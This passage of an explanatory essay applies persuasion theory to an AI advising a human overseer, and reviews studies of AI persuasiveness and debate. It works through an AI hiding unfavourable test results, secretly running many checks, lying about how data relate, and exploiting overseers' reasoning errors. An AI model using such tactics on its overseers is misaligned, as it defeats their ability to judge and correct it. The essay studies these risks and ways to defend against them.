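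The paper's leading example has three actions, which we can treat as rejecting a scheduling plan, running a pilot and adopting the plan everywhere. The overseer runs a pilot if she thinks the probability that the plan is good is at least 1/3, and adopts it everywhere if she thinks the probability is at least 2/3. The AI earns 0 if she rejects the plan, 2 if she runs a pilot and 3 if she adopts it everywhere. Suppose 120 of 400 plans are good.

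- *With full commitment*, the AI uses a public test that all 120 good plans and 240 of the bad ones pass. The overseer's belief after a pass is exactly 1/3, so she pilots all 360. The AI earns 720.
- *If the AI can also run one hidden test on half of the plans*, this policy fails. The AI would look for proof that a plan is good, show any it found and hide proof that a plan is bad. It would prove that 60 plans were good. Of the 300 that passed the public test without further proof, only 60 would be good, so the overseer would reject them.
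- *The AI's best equilibrium* uses a stricter public test that passes 120 good plans and 150 bad ones. Where it can run a hidden test, it uses one that all 60 good plans and 30 of the 75 bad ones pass. The overseer adopts these 90 plans everywhere and pilots the other 180 that passed in public. The AI earns 630.

The overseer gains from being suspicious. Suppose a good plan is worth 2/3 to her as a pilot and 1 if she adopts it everywhere, while a bad plan is worth −1/3 as a pilot and −1 everywhere. Her total is then 0 in the first case and 30 in the last. Full disclosure would give her 120.

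The paper calls a belief *credible* if the sender couldn't do better by revealing any state that the belief allows for. A belief of 1/3 isn't credible in this example, because the AI would like to prove that a good plan is good. In the running example, a committed AI leaves the overseer with a belief of 0 or 0.5. Both are credible, because at 0 the AI has nothing favourable to reveal, and at 0.5 she already approves. So there is an equilibrium in which the AI gets 60 plans in 100 approved, whatever she thinks about how many hidden tests it can run.

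### Where the two results differ

The two papers make different assumptions about how the receiver reacts to evidence she didn't expect. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem allows her to believe anything after an unexpected disclosure. In the three-action example, the overseer could see conclusive proof that a plan is good and still decide that it is bad. This would deter the AI from looking for proof, so the 720 policy would survive. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* requires her to rule out whatever the evidence rules out, which seems the better assumption for an overseer who can check the proof herself.

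Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement in an extension. For a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state, their condition for reaching the commitment payoff then matches the credibility condition. Under that requirement, the papers lead to the same conclusion, that the AI can keep its payoff when its testing is hidden in the running example but not in the three-action one.

The papers also differ in what the receiver always sees. In one model, an AI that can't run any hidden tests still has a public result, but in the other it has nothing to show. This is why a small chance of having no tests lowers the AI's approval rate only in Arieli and Stewart's model.

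For a yes/no overseer, both models have an equilibrium in which approval has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, the same as with a committed AI, but they don't guarantee that it will occur. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* shows that if the receiver puts some probability on infinitely many possible limits, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. In that equilibrium, the overseer assumes the worst about any inconclusive evidence, so the AI can't gain by offering it. In the running example, she would approve only the 30 good plans. Neither paper tests which equilibrium people or AI systems would reach.

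Knowing exactly how many tests the AI can run may not help the overseer. If she knows that the limit is ten, the AI can run its preferred public test, then run ten meaningless ones and show her every result. This proves that it has hidden nothing, and the paper shows that the sender, here the AI, then gets its commitment payoff in every equilibrium. The overseer is right 70% of the time. She was right 99.9% of the time in the earlier example, where the AI couldn't choose the test and she saw all ten results of a check that good plans pass 80% of the time and bad plans 5%. A complete log of the AI's tests therefore protects her much better if she, or someone she trusts, decides in advance which tests it must run.

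## How the overseer's prior beliefs change the answer

If the AI has committed to a policy the overseer knows and her approval threshold is 0.5, the likelihood ratio of her approval is (1 − p)/p for any prior p below 0.5. If her prior is 0.5 or higher, she would approve without any evidence, so the AI tells her nothing and the ratio is 1.

### Sceptics and believers

The table shows what a committed AI does with overseers who have different priors. The last column assumes that 30% of plans are good, whatever the overseer believes.

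| Overseer's prior | Likelihood ratio of her approval | Plans she expects to approve | Her decisions that are right if her prior is accurate | Her decisions that are right if 30% of plans are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 20% | 90% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 40% | 80% | 82.5% |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 80% | 60% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 100% | 70% | 30% |

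An outsider can therefore learn more from a sceptic's approval than from a believer's. Suppose a regulator thinks that 30% of plans are good. If the AI designed its policy for an overseer with a prior of 0.1, her approval raises the regulator's probability that a plan is good from 0.3 to 0.79. If the AI designed it for an overseer with a prior of 0.5, her approval leaves that probability at 0.3. The sceptic herself reaches a probability of only 0.5, because her low prior offsets the stronger evidence.

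The strength of the evidence depends on the policy, though, not on who approves. If a sceptic and a believer sit on the same board and the AI needs both votes, it has to use a policy that convinces the sceptic. Both then approve the same plans, so the believer's approval also has a ratio of 9.

A sceptic can also misjudge the AI's policy. In the earlier example of hidden search, a pass looks 16 times as likely for a good plan as for a bad one, but the true ratio is 1.05 if the AI secretly ran 60 checks. An overseer with a prior of 0.1 who thought the AI had run one check would raise her probability that the plan is good to 0.64 and approve it. Her scepticism would add almost nothing to the value of her approval as evidence.

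An overseer who is too sceptical does well against a committed AI that knows her prior. If she thinks that 10% of plans are good when 30% are, the AI can recommend only 1 in 9 of the bad plans, and she is right about 92 plans in 100. Her mistaken belief works like the stricter approval rule that helped her earlier, but she isn't tempted to abandon it because she really believes it. The mistake hurts her when the evidence is fixed. If the AI can send only a message that goes out for 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, she rejects everything and is right 70% of the time, while an overseer with an accurate prior would be right 80% of the time.

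### When the AI and the overseer start from different beliefs

*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a sender and a receiver who disagree about how likely each state is. Each knows the other's prior, and neither treats it as a reason to change their own. They agree on how likely each message is in each state, and neither rules out any state at the start.

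Under these conditions, the two posteriors are tied together. For a good or bad plan, the rule is:

overseer's posterior odds = AI's posterior odds × (overseer's prior odds ÷ AI's prior odds)

Suppose the AI estimates that 30% of plans are good and the overseer thinks that 10% are. Her prior odds are 1:9 and the AI's are 3:7, so her odds are 7/27 of the AI's before and after any message. A message that raises her belief that a plan is good to 0.5 must raise the AI's to 0.79. Alonso and Câmara conclude that disagreement gives the sender no new ways to persuade, since each distribution of the sender's beliefs produces exactly one distribution of the receiver's.

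Disagreement between the AI's and the overseer's priors changes which policy the AI prefers. Suppose again that the overseer gives the AI's project a share of a computing budget equal to her belief that it is good, and that the AI's payoff is its share. With a shared prior, the AI is indifferent between all policies. If the AI thinks the project has a 0.3 probability of being good and she thinks 0.1, the AI expects 30% of the budget from full disclosure and 10% from silence, so it reveals everything. If her prior is 0.5, it expects 30% from full disclosure and 50% from silence, so it says nothing and she remains overoptimistic.

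With three or more possible states, the AI can usually gain from partial disclosure even when the overseer is overoptimistic. In an example adapted from Alonso and Câmara, a project's benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the overseer sets its staffing level equal to the benefit she expects. The AI gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while the overseer gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50.

- If the AI says nothing, she assigns 1.7.
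- If the AI reveals the benefit, it expects her to assign 1.1 on average.
- If the AI reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5, she assigns 1.5 when it is and 1.83 when it isn't. The AI thinks the second case has a probability of 0.9, so it expects 1.8.

The overseer thinks the second case has a probability of only 0.6. The AI gains because it is more confident than she is that she will get the message she reacts well to. Alonso and Câmara prove that such a policy exists for almost every pair of priors when there are at least three states and the receiver acts on her average estimate.

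If an overseer can only approve or reject a plan, and the AI gains equally from every approval, different prior beliefs alone never lead the AI to disclose everything, unless she approves only when she is certain the plan is good. Full disclosure requires that, at every belief a message could produce, the AI does at least as well by going on to reveal the truth. This fails at the belief where she is just willing to approve, because the AI already has her approval and would lose it for every plan that turned out to be bad.

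Alonso and Câmara also show that a sender whose prior differs from the receiver's chooses the same policy as one who shares the receiver's prior but values outcomes differently. If an AI thinks a plan has a 30% chance of being good and the overseer thinks 10%, the AI discloses as if it shared her estimate but valued approval of a good plan at 3 and of a bad plan at 0.78. An overseer who studies only the AI's disclosure policy therefore can't tell whether its beliefs or its aims differ from hers.

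### When the AI doesn't know her prior

The committed AI's best policy raises the overseer's belief exactly to her approval threshold, so it fails if the AI even slightly overestimates her prior. If the AI designs its policy for a prior of 0.3 and hers is 0.29, a recommendation raises her belief only to 0.488, below her threshold of 0.5, and she rejects every plan.

*Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) studies a sender who knows only a set of priors that the receiver might hold and judges each policy by the prior in the set that is worst for the sender. With two states, the worst prior is always the lowest one. If the AI knows only that the overseer's prior is between 0.1 and 0.3, it designs its policy for 0.1. Suppose her prior is 0.3 and is accurate. Out of 100 plans, she approves 30 good ones and about 8 bad ones, whereas an AI that knew her prior would have got 60 approved.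 A good plan is 9 times as likely to be approved as a bad one, and she is right 92% of the time instead of 70%.

This gain depends on the AI planning for the worst case. An AI that maximised its average number of approvals might ignore the sceptics. If 30 of 100 plans are good and the AI targets an overseer with a prior of 0.3, she approves 60 plans, but a sceptic with a prior of 0.1 approves none. If it targets the sceptic, either overseer approves about 38. The AI therefore supplies the stronger evidence only if the chance that it faces the sceptic is above 37%.

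The AI may also learn the overseer's prior from her past decisions. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) models a sender who works out which priors are consistent with the receiver's past decisions and then looks for a policy that performs well across those priors. Suppose an overseer once rejected a plan on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 and approved one on evidence with a ratio of 10. A cautious AI would supply evidence with a ratio of 10, because that is the weakest evidence it knows she accepts. Each approval on weaker evidence lowers this figure, so an overseer who wants to keep benefiting from the AI's uncertainty has a reason not to let it see her full record of decisions.

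With more than two states, the AI's uncertainty about the overseer's prior can lead it to recommend more of the worst plans. In Kosterina's three-state example, applied to an AI, a plan is worth 0, 1 or 2, and the overseer approves it if its expected value is at least 1.6. Suppose the AI and the overseer both believe these values have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The AI then recommends every plan worth 1 or 2 and one in eight of those worth 0. Now suppose the AI knows that the overseer gives a probability of 1/2 to a plan being worth 2, but doesn't know how she divides the rest between 0 and 1. It then does best by recommending all the plans worth 2, two thirds of those worth 1 and a quarter of those worth 0.

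The worst plans get through twice as often because it is now too risky for the AI to rely on any one kind of weak plan. The AI recommends each weak kind at a rate inversely proportional to how far that kind falls short of 1.6. If the overseer does believe in an even split, the recommended plans are worth 1.6 on average under either policy, so she is no better off.

Kosterina proves that, in her general model, the receiver strictly prefers a sender who doesn't know the receiver's prior to one who knows it exactly. If the sender knows even less about the prior, both the sender and the receiver can be worse off, but the receiver always benefits once the sender recommends some cases of every kind.

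### When the AI doesn't know what else she will learn

An AI might know the overseer's prior but not what she will hear from others. *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) models a sender who has a best guess about the receiver's other sources but doesn't fully trust it. The sender first keeps only the policies that do best if another source sees the sender's message and reveals whatever would hurt the sender most. From those, it picks the one that does best if its guess is right.

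This forces full disclosure in the running example. Suppose the AI recommends 30 good plans and 30 bad ones, and another source then proves that one of the good plans is good. The overseer approves that plan, but only 29 of the other 59 are good, so she rejects them all. The AI's approvals fall from 60 to 1. If the AI had revealed everything, no other source could have reduced its 30 approvals.

Full disclosure isn't always necessary. In Dworczak and Pavan's example, a defendant is innocent with probability 1/2, guilty of a misdemeanour with probability 1/4 and guilty of a felony with probability 1/4. The judge convicts if she is at least two thirds sure of guilt. When she convicts, she gives the maximum sentence if she thinks a felony is at least as likely as a misdemeanour, and a shorter one otherwise. The prosecutor wants to maximise the average sentence.

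- *If he is the only source*, he does best by declaring half of the innocent defendants innocent and calling everyone else guilty. The judge then gives the maximum sentence in 75% of cases. But a hostile witness could identify a few of the felons, which would push her belief about the rest just below two thirds, and she would acquit almost everyone.
- *If he fears such a witness*, he always reveals innocence but doesn't say which crime a guilty defendant committed. Without a witness, the judge gives the maximum sentence in 50% of cases. The most a hostile witness can do is reveal the crime, which leaves the prosecutor with what he would have got from full disclosure.

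Dworczak and Pavan prove that the sender has to keep certain states apart and can blend the others as before. In the running example, the AI has to keep the good and bad states apart.

An overseer may gain nothing from a check that the AI expects, as in the earlier example where the AI recommended more bad plans to compensate. These results suggest that she gains more if the AI can't predict what she will find out, but the AI must also take the possibility of a hostile source seriously. In the running example, an AI that maximised a weighted average of its approvals with and without a hostile source would switch to full disclosure only if the hostile case had a weight of more than one half.

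### When the prior covers many related facts

An overseer who must judge several facts has beliefs about how likely each one is to be true and how they are correlated. The yes/no guessing model of Yachbes and Tardos shows how much the beliefs about correlation matter. In this model, there are n facts, fact i is true with probability pᵢ, and a committed AI wants the human to guess "yes" as often as possible. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the AI can raise the human's score by at most half.

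1. As with a single plan, the human's and the AI's points on a fact add up to at most 2 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Their total scores therefore add up to at most n plus the expected number of true facts.
2. The human's score is largest when the AI's is smallest, so the proof needs a score that the AI can always reach. The AI can draw an imaginary second world at random from the prior and show her the real world and the imaginary one without indicating which is which. She considers them equally likely, so she is willing to guess "yes" on every fact that is true in either.
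3. She then guesses "yes" on fact i with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)². This is always at least halfway between pᵢ, the AI's score on that fact under full disclosure, and the most that any policy could achieve, which is 2pᵢ or 1, whichever is smaller.
4. Since the AI's best policy does at least this well, the human's score is at most halfway between her score from the prior alone and a perfect n. She can always get at least n/2 by guessing, so her score rises by at most half.

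An AI that follows its own best policy removes at most half of the mistakes the overseer would have made without it, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it removes any.

The human gains nothing when the facts are independent, because the AI can then treat each fact separately, as the committed AI treats a single plan. The AI reaches its maximum on every fact, and step 1 leaves the human with exactly the score she would get from her prior alone.

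The six-fact case of Yachbes and Tardos shows how she can gain when the facts are related. We could think of the facts as six claims about a hospital's new scheduling system, with six possible situations:

| Situation | Probability | Facts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| B | 0.2 | 3 |
| C | 0.2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| D | 0.1 | 1, 4, 5 |
| E | 0.1 | 1, 5, 6 |
| F | 0.1 | 1, 4, 6 |

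Fact 3 is true with probability 0.4 and every other fact with probability 0.5, so she gets 3.1 facts right on average from her prior. In the policy they construct, each message narrows the situations to two equally likely ones:

| Message | Probability | Facts she guesses are true | Facts she gets right on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| D or F | 0.2 | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| A or B | 0.4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 |
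| C or E | 0.2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 |
| A or C | 0.2 | all six | 3.5 |

The overseer now gets 3.9 right, which is 39/31 times 3.1. The AI gets 5 "yes" guesses on average, and Yachbes and Tardos prove that no policy gets it more.

But the AI would also get 5 if it said nothing. Five of the facts are equally likely to be true or false, and the model lets an indifferent human guess "yes" on all of them. The AI is therefore indifferent between a policy that gives her 3.9 and silence, which gives her 3.1. The ratio of 39/31 comes from the policy that is best for her among those equally good for the AI, and an AI that doesn't care about her score has no reason to choose it. The largest possible ratio is unknown, but it lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

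### An AI that may be friend or foe

The AI in these models has a known aim. Fudenberg and Liang instead study a designer who doesn't know whether the AI wants to help or harm her. Their AI can lie, so no disclosure policy binds it, but its report must match the data she already has.

The designer decides which patients should get a risky treatment. She gains 1 for each treated patient who needs it, loses 1 for each treated patient who doesn't, and gets 0 for everyone else. She knows what share of patients need the treatment, and she chooses an additional attribute for the AI to use, such as a pattern in the patient's heartbeat. She knows how common the attribute is but not how it relates to the need for treatment. The AI reports that relationship to her. She treats a group if, according to the AI, at least half of its patients need treatment.

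In the earlier example with groups of 40% and 60%, an honest report could lead her to treat exactly the right 40 patients in 100, for a result of +40. A false report could lead her to treat the other 60, for a result of −60.

She can limit the damage by choosing an attribute that singles out fewer patients. Fudenberg and Liang find three choices that matter. At the *distrust point* the AI gets no attribute, and she relies on her own data. At the *trust point*, the attribute singles out as many patients as need treatment. At the *hedge point*, it singles out a smaller group. For 100 patients of whom 40 need treatment, the results are:

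| Patients the attribute singles out | Best case, aligned AI | Worst case, misaligned AI | Average if the worst case has weight 0.2 | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (distrust) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Just under 20 (hedge) | +20 | −20 | +12 | +4 | −4 |
| 40 (trust) | +40 | −60 | +20 | 0 | −20 |

The weight on the worst case can represent the probability that the AI is misaligned. The overseer should choose trust if this probability is below 1/3, the hedge if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and distrust if it is above 1/2.

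The hedge point exists only if between 1/3 and 2/3 of patients need treatment. The AI's most harmful lies are about the larger group, and it must claim that at least half of that group needs treatment to get the overseer to treat it. Suppose 30 patients in 100 need treatment and the attribute singles out 30. The AI would have to claim that at least 35 of the other 70 need treatment, which contradicts the overseer's data. It can therefore lie only about the 30, so the trust point gives +30 or −30. Each patient added to the singled-out group then raises the best case by 1 and lowers the worst case by 1, so she should choose full trust if the weight on the worst case is below 1/2 and no trust if it is above. If more than 2/3 of patients need treatment, she treats everyone by default and the same argument holds in reverse.

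A lying AI therefore has the most room to mislead the designer when her own data put the chance that a patient needs treatment near 50%. Fudenberg and Liang give an example with two groups of heart patients, in which 65% and 52% need the treatment. As the designer puts more weight on the worst case, she switches to hedging at a weight of about 0.13 for the first group and 0.48 for the second. Hedging gives up much more of the AI's possible benefit in the second group, because it lets the AI influence only 4% of those patients, compared with 30% in the first. Above a weight of 0.5, she stops using the AI for both groups.

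The practical advice is to let the AI single out only rare groups. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, a misaligned AI can cause at most 1% of patients to be mistreated. If 30% of a hospital's patients need treatment and the hospital can accept mistreating 10%, it can give the AI one attribute that covers 10% of patients or several rarer ones that add up to 10%.

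The designer can do better if she knows something about the attribute. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the worst case has a weight of 0.5. Without that knowledge, she would gain nothing from the AI at this weight. According to formulas in Fudenberg and Liang, she should look for an attribute that could prove a patient needs treatment but could never lower the chance of need below about 16%. Such an attribute can single out 16 patients in 100 who all need treatment, while the other 84 still have a 16% chance of needing it. With attributes like this, she gains from using the AI until the weight on the worst case reaches about 0.71.

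### How much depends on the AI being hostile

In this model's worst case, the AI is hostile and the attribute relates to the need for treatment in the most harmful way. Suppose 30 of 100 patients need treatment and 30 have the attribute.

- *If those 30 are the patients who need it*, an aligned AI gains the designer 30. A hostile AI can't steer her to the other 70, so it claims that the attribute is uninformative. She treats nobody and gets 0.
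- *If none of those 30 need it*, an aligned AI reports this and she gets 0. A hostile AI claims that they all do, and she gets −30.

The truth about the attribute doesn't depend on which AI she has, so the gap between the two AIs is 30 in each case, not the 60 between the best and worst cases. If these are the only two possibilities, she should use the AI when the group is more likely to need treatment than the AI is to be hostile. So she could use an AI that was 60% likely to be hostile if she were 70% sure that the group needs treatment. Fudenberg and Liang list the extreme truth as one of the assumptions that future work could relax.

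An AI that gains from every treatment, like the approval-seeking AI in the running example, would be less dangerous here. It would claim that the 30 patients need treatment in both cases, which gives the overseer +30 in the first and −30 in the second. But in the 40/60 example, where 40% of patients need treatment, the same AI would rather have 60 patients treated than 40, so it would tell the same lie as a hostile AI.

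The answer also depends on the payoffs. If treating the wrong patient did nine times as much harm as treating the right one did good, the best case would be +30 and the worst −270, and she should trust the AI only if she gave the worst case a weight below 0.1.

The model covers only one decision, which favours an AI that lies. In the 40/60 example, the misaligned AI claims that two thirds of the larger group need treatment when none of them do. Suppose the designer first treated five members of that group. If the claim were true, the chance that none of the five would benefit is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%, so a small pilot would almost certainly expose the lie. Fudenberg and Liang leave repeated decisions and partly aligned AIs to future work.

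*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that handing over particular types of problem can be rational even when the AI is moderately misaligned, if its better accuracy or wider reach brings large enough gains. It also proves that handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment when the AI's values differ from the human's and both face the same mix of problems. An overseer who takes this view needs to estimate both how likely the AI is to be misaligned and how much more accurate it is on each type of problem.

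## How the gap in ability changes the answer

A misaligned AI may still deserve some trust if it is more accurate than its overseer, so greater ability isn't always a reason to trust it less. But an AI can be more able than its overseer in three ways. It can know more about the plan, it can search more by trying far more tests, arguments and wordings than she sees, and it can exploit her errors by predicting which messages she will misread. More knowledge never harms an overseer who reasons correctly and knows the AI's policy, and more search harms her only if she misjudges how much the AI has searched.

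### Knowing more

In the running example, the AI knows for certain whether each plan is good. To isolate the effect of knowledge, we can start with an AI that has only a private test, which gives the right answer for the same fixed share of good and bad plans. The overseer knows how accurate the test is and how the AI turns results into recommendations. With a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the AI's best policy is to recommend every plan that passes, plus as many failing plans as it can while the overseer still accepts its recommendations.

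| Accuracy of the AI's test | Plans she approves | Likelihood ratio of approval | Her decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | no approvals | 70% |
| 70% | 42% | 2.33 | 70% |
| 80% | 50% | 2.33 | 70% |
| 90% | 56% | 2.33 | 70% |
| 100% | 60% | 2.33 | 70% |

The AI gains from knowing more, up to the p/t cap of 60 plans in 100. However much the AI knows, the overseer does at least as well as if she ignored it, provided she knows its policy and updates correctly.

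In this model, even a very capable AI has limited power to persuade an overseer who knows its policy and updates correctly. If she gives a claim a probability of 1%, the AI can make her 90% sure of it in at most about 1 in 900 of the cases where the claim is false. An AI that can reliably do better is exploiting a mistake she makes, either about how it chooses its messages or about what to conclude from them.

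### Searching more

In the earlier example of hidden search, the AI ran 60 checks on each plan while the overseer thought it had run one, and she was right about only 33 plans in 100. If she had known about the other 59 checks, she would have rejected every plan and been right about 70 in 100.

A wider gap makes this mistake easier. She has to estimate how many tests an AI could have run, or how many drafts of a summary it could have compared, and her own working speed is a poor guide. She might reasonably assume it compared three drafts when it compared three thousand.

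### What errors do to the evidence

Suppose the AI recommends all the good plans and a growing share of the bad ones, and the overseer mistakenly keeps approving whatever it recommends. An overseer who made no mistakes would stop once the AI recommended more than 3 in 7 of the bad plans.

| Bad plans she approves | Likelihood ratio of approval | Plans she approves | Share of approved plans that are good | Her decisions that are right |
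|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 2.33 | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 1.67 | 72% | 42% | 58% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 86% | 35% | 44% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 30% | 30% |

None of these figures depends on how sure she feels. She might be 95% sure of each plan in the last row, even though her approval there provides no evidence.

She can sometimes detect the mistake by counting her approvals. If she approves 60 plans in 100 and is 90% sure of each, she expects 54 of them to be good, but only 30 of the 100 are good. If her confidence is accurate, her approval rate multiplied by her average confidence in the approved plans can't exceed the prior. This check doesn't catch every mistake. If the AI recommended 30 plans at random and she was 90% sure of each, she would expect 27 to be good, which is possible, but only about 9 would be. She can detect that mistake only by looking at how the approved plans turn out.

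### Where the errors come from

**Neglecting selection.** An overseer may treat the evidence she sees as if nobody had chosen it. In the computing-budget example, suppose the AI shows only test scores above 50. If she assumes that a project without a score is average, she gives it 50% of the budget, though such projects have an average score of 25. Across all projects, she gives 62.5% on average instead of 50%.

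The overseer may lack the skill to follow the AI's arguments. Suppose the AI argues for every plan, and its argument for a bad plan always contains a flaw. If she spots 80% of these flaws, she approves 30 good plans and 14 bad ones, so 68% of the plans she approves are good. If the arguments become more technical and she spots only 20%, she approves the same 30 good plans and 56 bad ones, so only 35% are good. If she still thinks she spots 80%, her confidence in each approval stays at 68%. She can't see the flaws she missed, but finding flaws in only 14 plans when she expected 56 is a clue that she is missing some.

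**Adopting the AI's reading of the data.** Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a persuader who can't hide or change the data but can suggest how to interpret it. The receiver adopts the suggested interpretation if the data are more likely under it than under her own, and then uses it to update her beliefs correctly.

In the running example, suppose the overseer has the full test log. The AI tells her that a good plan would certainly produce this log and that a bad plan would produce it with probability x.

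1. Under this reading, the overall probability of the log is 0.3 + 0.7x.
2. She adopts the reading if that is higher than the probability her own reading gave the log.
3. Her posterior is then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7x).

If x is 0, the log has a probability of 0.3 and proves that the plan is good. The AI can therefore use any log that the overseer's own reading made less than 30% likely as proof. To raise her belief that the plan is good to 0.5, it needs only a log that her reading made less than 60% likely. Almost any detailed log qualifies, because 20 pass/fail tests have more than a million possible outcomes, each unlikely in advance. More data can give the AI more room to reinterpret it. The overseer's best protection is to write down, before she sees the log, what she would expect from a good plan and from a bad one, and to ignore any readings the AI offers afterwards.

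**Weighing evidence wrongly.** *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) extends Kamenica and Gentzkow's graph method to a large class of mistakes in updating, and asks when persuasion harms a receiver who makes them. The direction of the mistake matters a great deal. Suppose an overseer overreacts to evidence, treating a likelihood ratio as if it were its own square. She approves a plan once the true ratio reaches about 1.53, so a committed AI can recommend 65% of the bad plans. She approves 76 of every 100 plans and judges about 54 of the 100 correctly. An overseer who underreacts, treating a ratio as its square root, approves only once the true ratio reaches 5.4. The AI can then recommend only 18% of the bad plans, and she judges about 87 of every 100 plans correctly. The guarantee that persuasion can't harm a receiver, which one paper extended to one kind of biased receiver,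 therefore doesn't cover every bias.

### How persuasive AI systems are

The theory doesn't determine how large these errors are in practice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of AI and human persuaders. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

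The human persuaders had strong reasons to try, since the best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. The elite debaters included four world champions. Some debaters returned for a second round after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved agreement | Extra points the AI gained |
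|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

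The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When held to human length and typing speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up.

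That last result is the most worrying for an overseer. If false claims move her as much as true ones, the AI can argue as effectively for a bad plan as for a good one, and the likelihood ratio of her approval falls towards 1. The result also suggests the simple precaution of limiting how much and how fast the AI may write. That removes the AI's advantage over human persuaders but doesn't make its claims more accurate.

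The AI was still far from able to persuade people of almost anything. It moved agreement by about 13 points on average, and 48% of the people who began opposed to a position ended up supporting it. The debaters had also chosen the ten positions because they expected to argue them well. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The fading matters less for an overseer, because a plan she approves today may be running long before she changes her mind.

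We can't calculate a likelihood ratio from these experiments, because that requires questions with known correct answers, and questions about policy positions don't have them.

### When one adviser argues for an assigned answer

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid 888 people for correct answers in a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some people took the quiz alone, and the others chatted with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. A random draw for each question decided whether the persuader should argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

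| Persuader | People who gave the persuader's answer when it was right | When it was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Paid humans | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.4 |

Claude was more persuasive than the humans, but its success was weaker evidence that an answer was right. It outperformed them by 3.5 points when arguing for the right answer and by 10.3 points when arguing for the wrong one. The gain was smaller for right answers partly because people already gave them so often that there was little room to improve. An outsider who thought an answer had a 0.3 chance of being right would raise that to 0.51 on learning that a human had talked someone into it, but only to 0.45 if Claude had. With a threshold of 0.5, she would accept the answer if the persuader was human and reject it if the persuader was Claude.

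The quiz takers knew that their partner's advice might not be helpful, and Claude's influence declined as the quiz went on. They also knew some of the answers, which keeps the ratio above 1. People's own knowledge helps much less on unfamiliar topics.

Researchers who study how weaker judges can oversee stronger AI systems call a similar set-up *consultancy*. A single model argues for an answer, and the judge questions it and decides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews three earlier studies in which judges did worse under consultancy than in debates, where two models argue for opposite answers. In the human consultancies, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

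The latest test is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well. The judges were non-experts, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued sometimes for the true statement and sometimes for the false one, while the judge asked questions. Judges chose the true statement 51.25% of the time before the conversation and 48.75% afterwards, a change well within chance.

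The likelihood ratio follows from the judge's accuracy alone. If the consultant argues for the true statement half the time, her accuracy is one half plus half the difference between how often she accepts its true statements and how often she accepts its false ones. At 48.75% accuracy, that difference is −2.5 percentage points. She was therefore no more likely to accept the consultant's statement when it was true than when it was false, and the ratio was about 1.

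Judges who read a debate between two copies of the same model improved their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. They started lower than the consultancy group and finished about 9 points above it, so the advantage of debate in this experiment is less certain than the improvement alone suggests.

Carro and colleagues also asked judges how confident they were, but they report how confidence related to accuracy only for judges who had read debates. For those judges, confidence was a useful but imperfect signal. They were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

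A one-sided argument can also mislead a judge who knows the subject. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than Opus 4.5, chose the true statement 84.4% of the time when judging on its own and 76.6% of the time after Opus 4.5 had argued with it.

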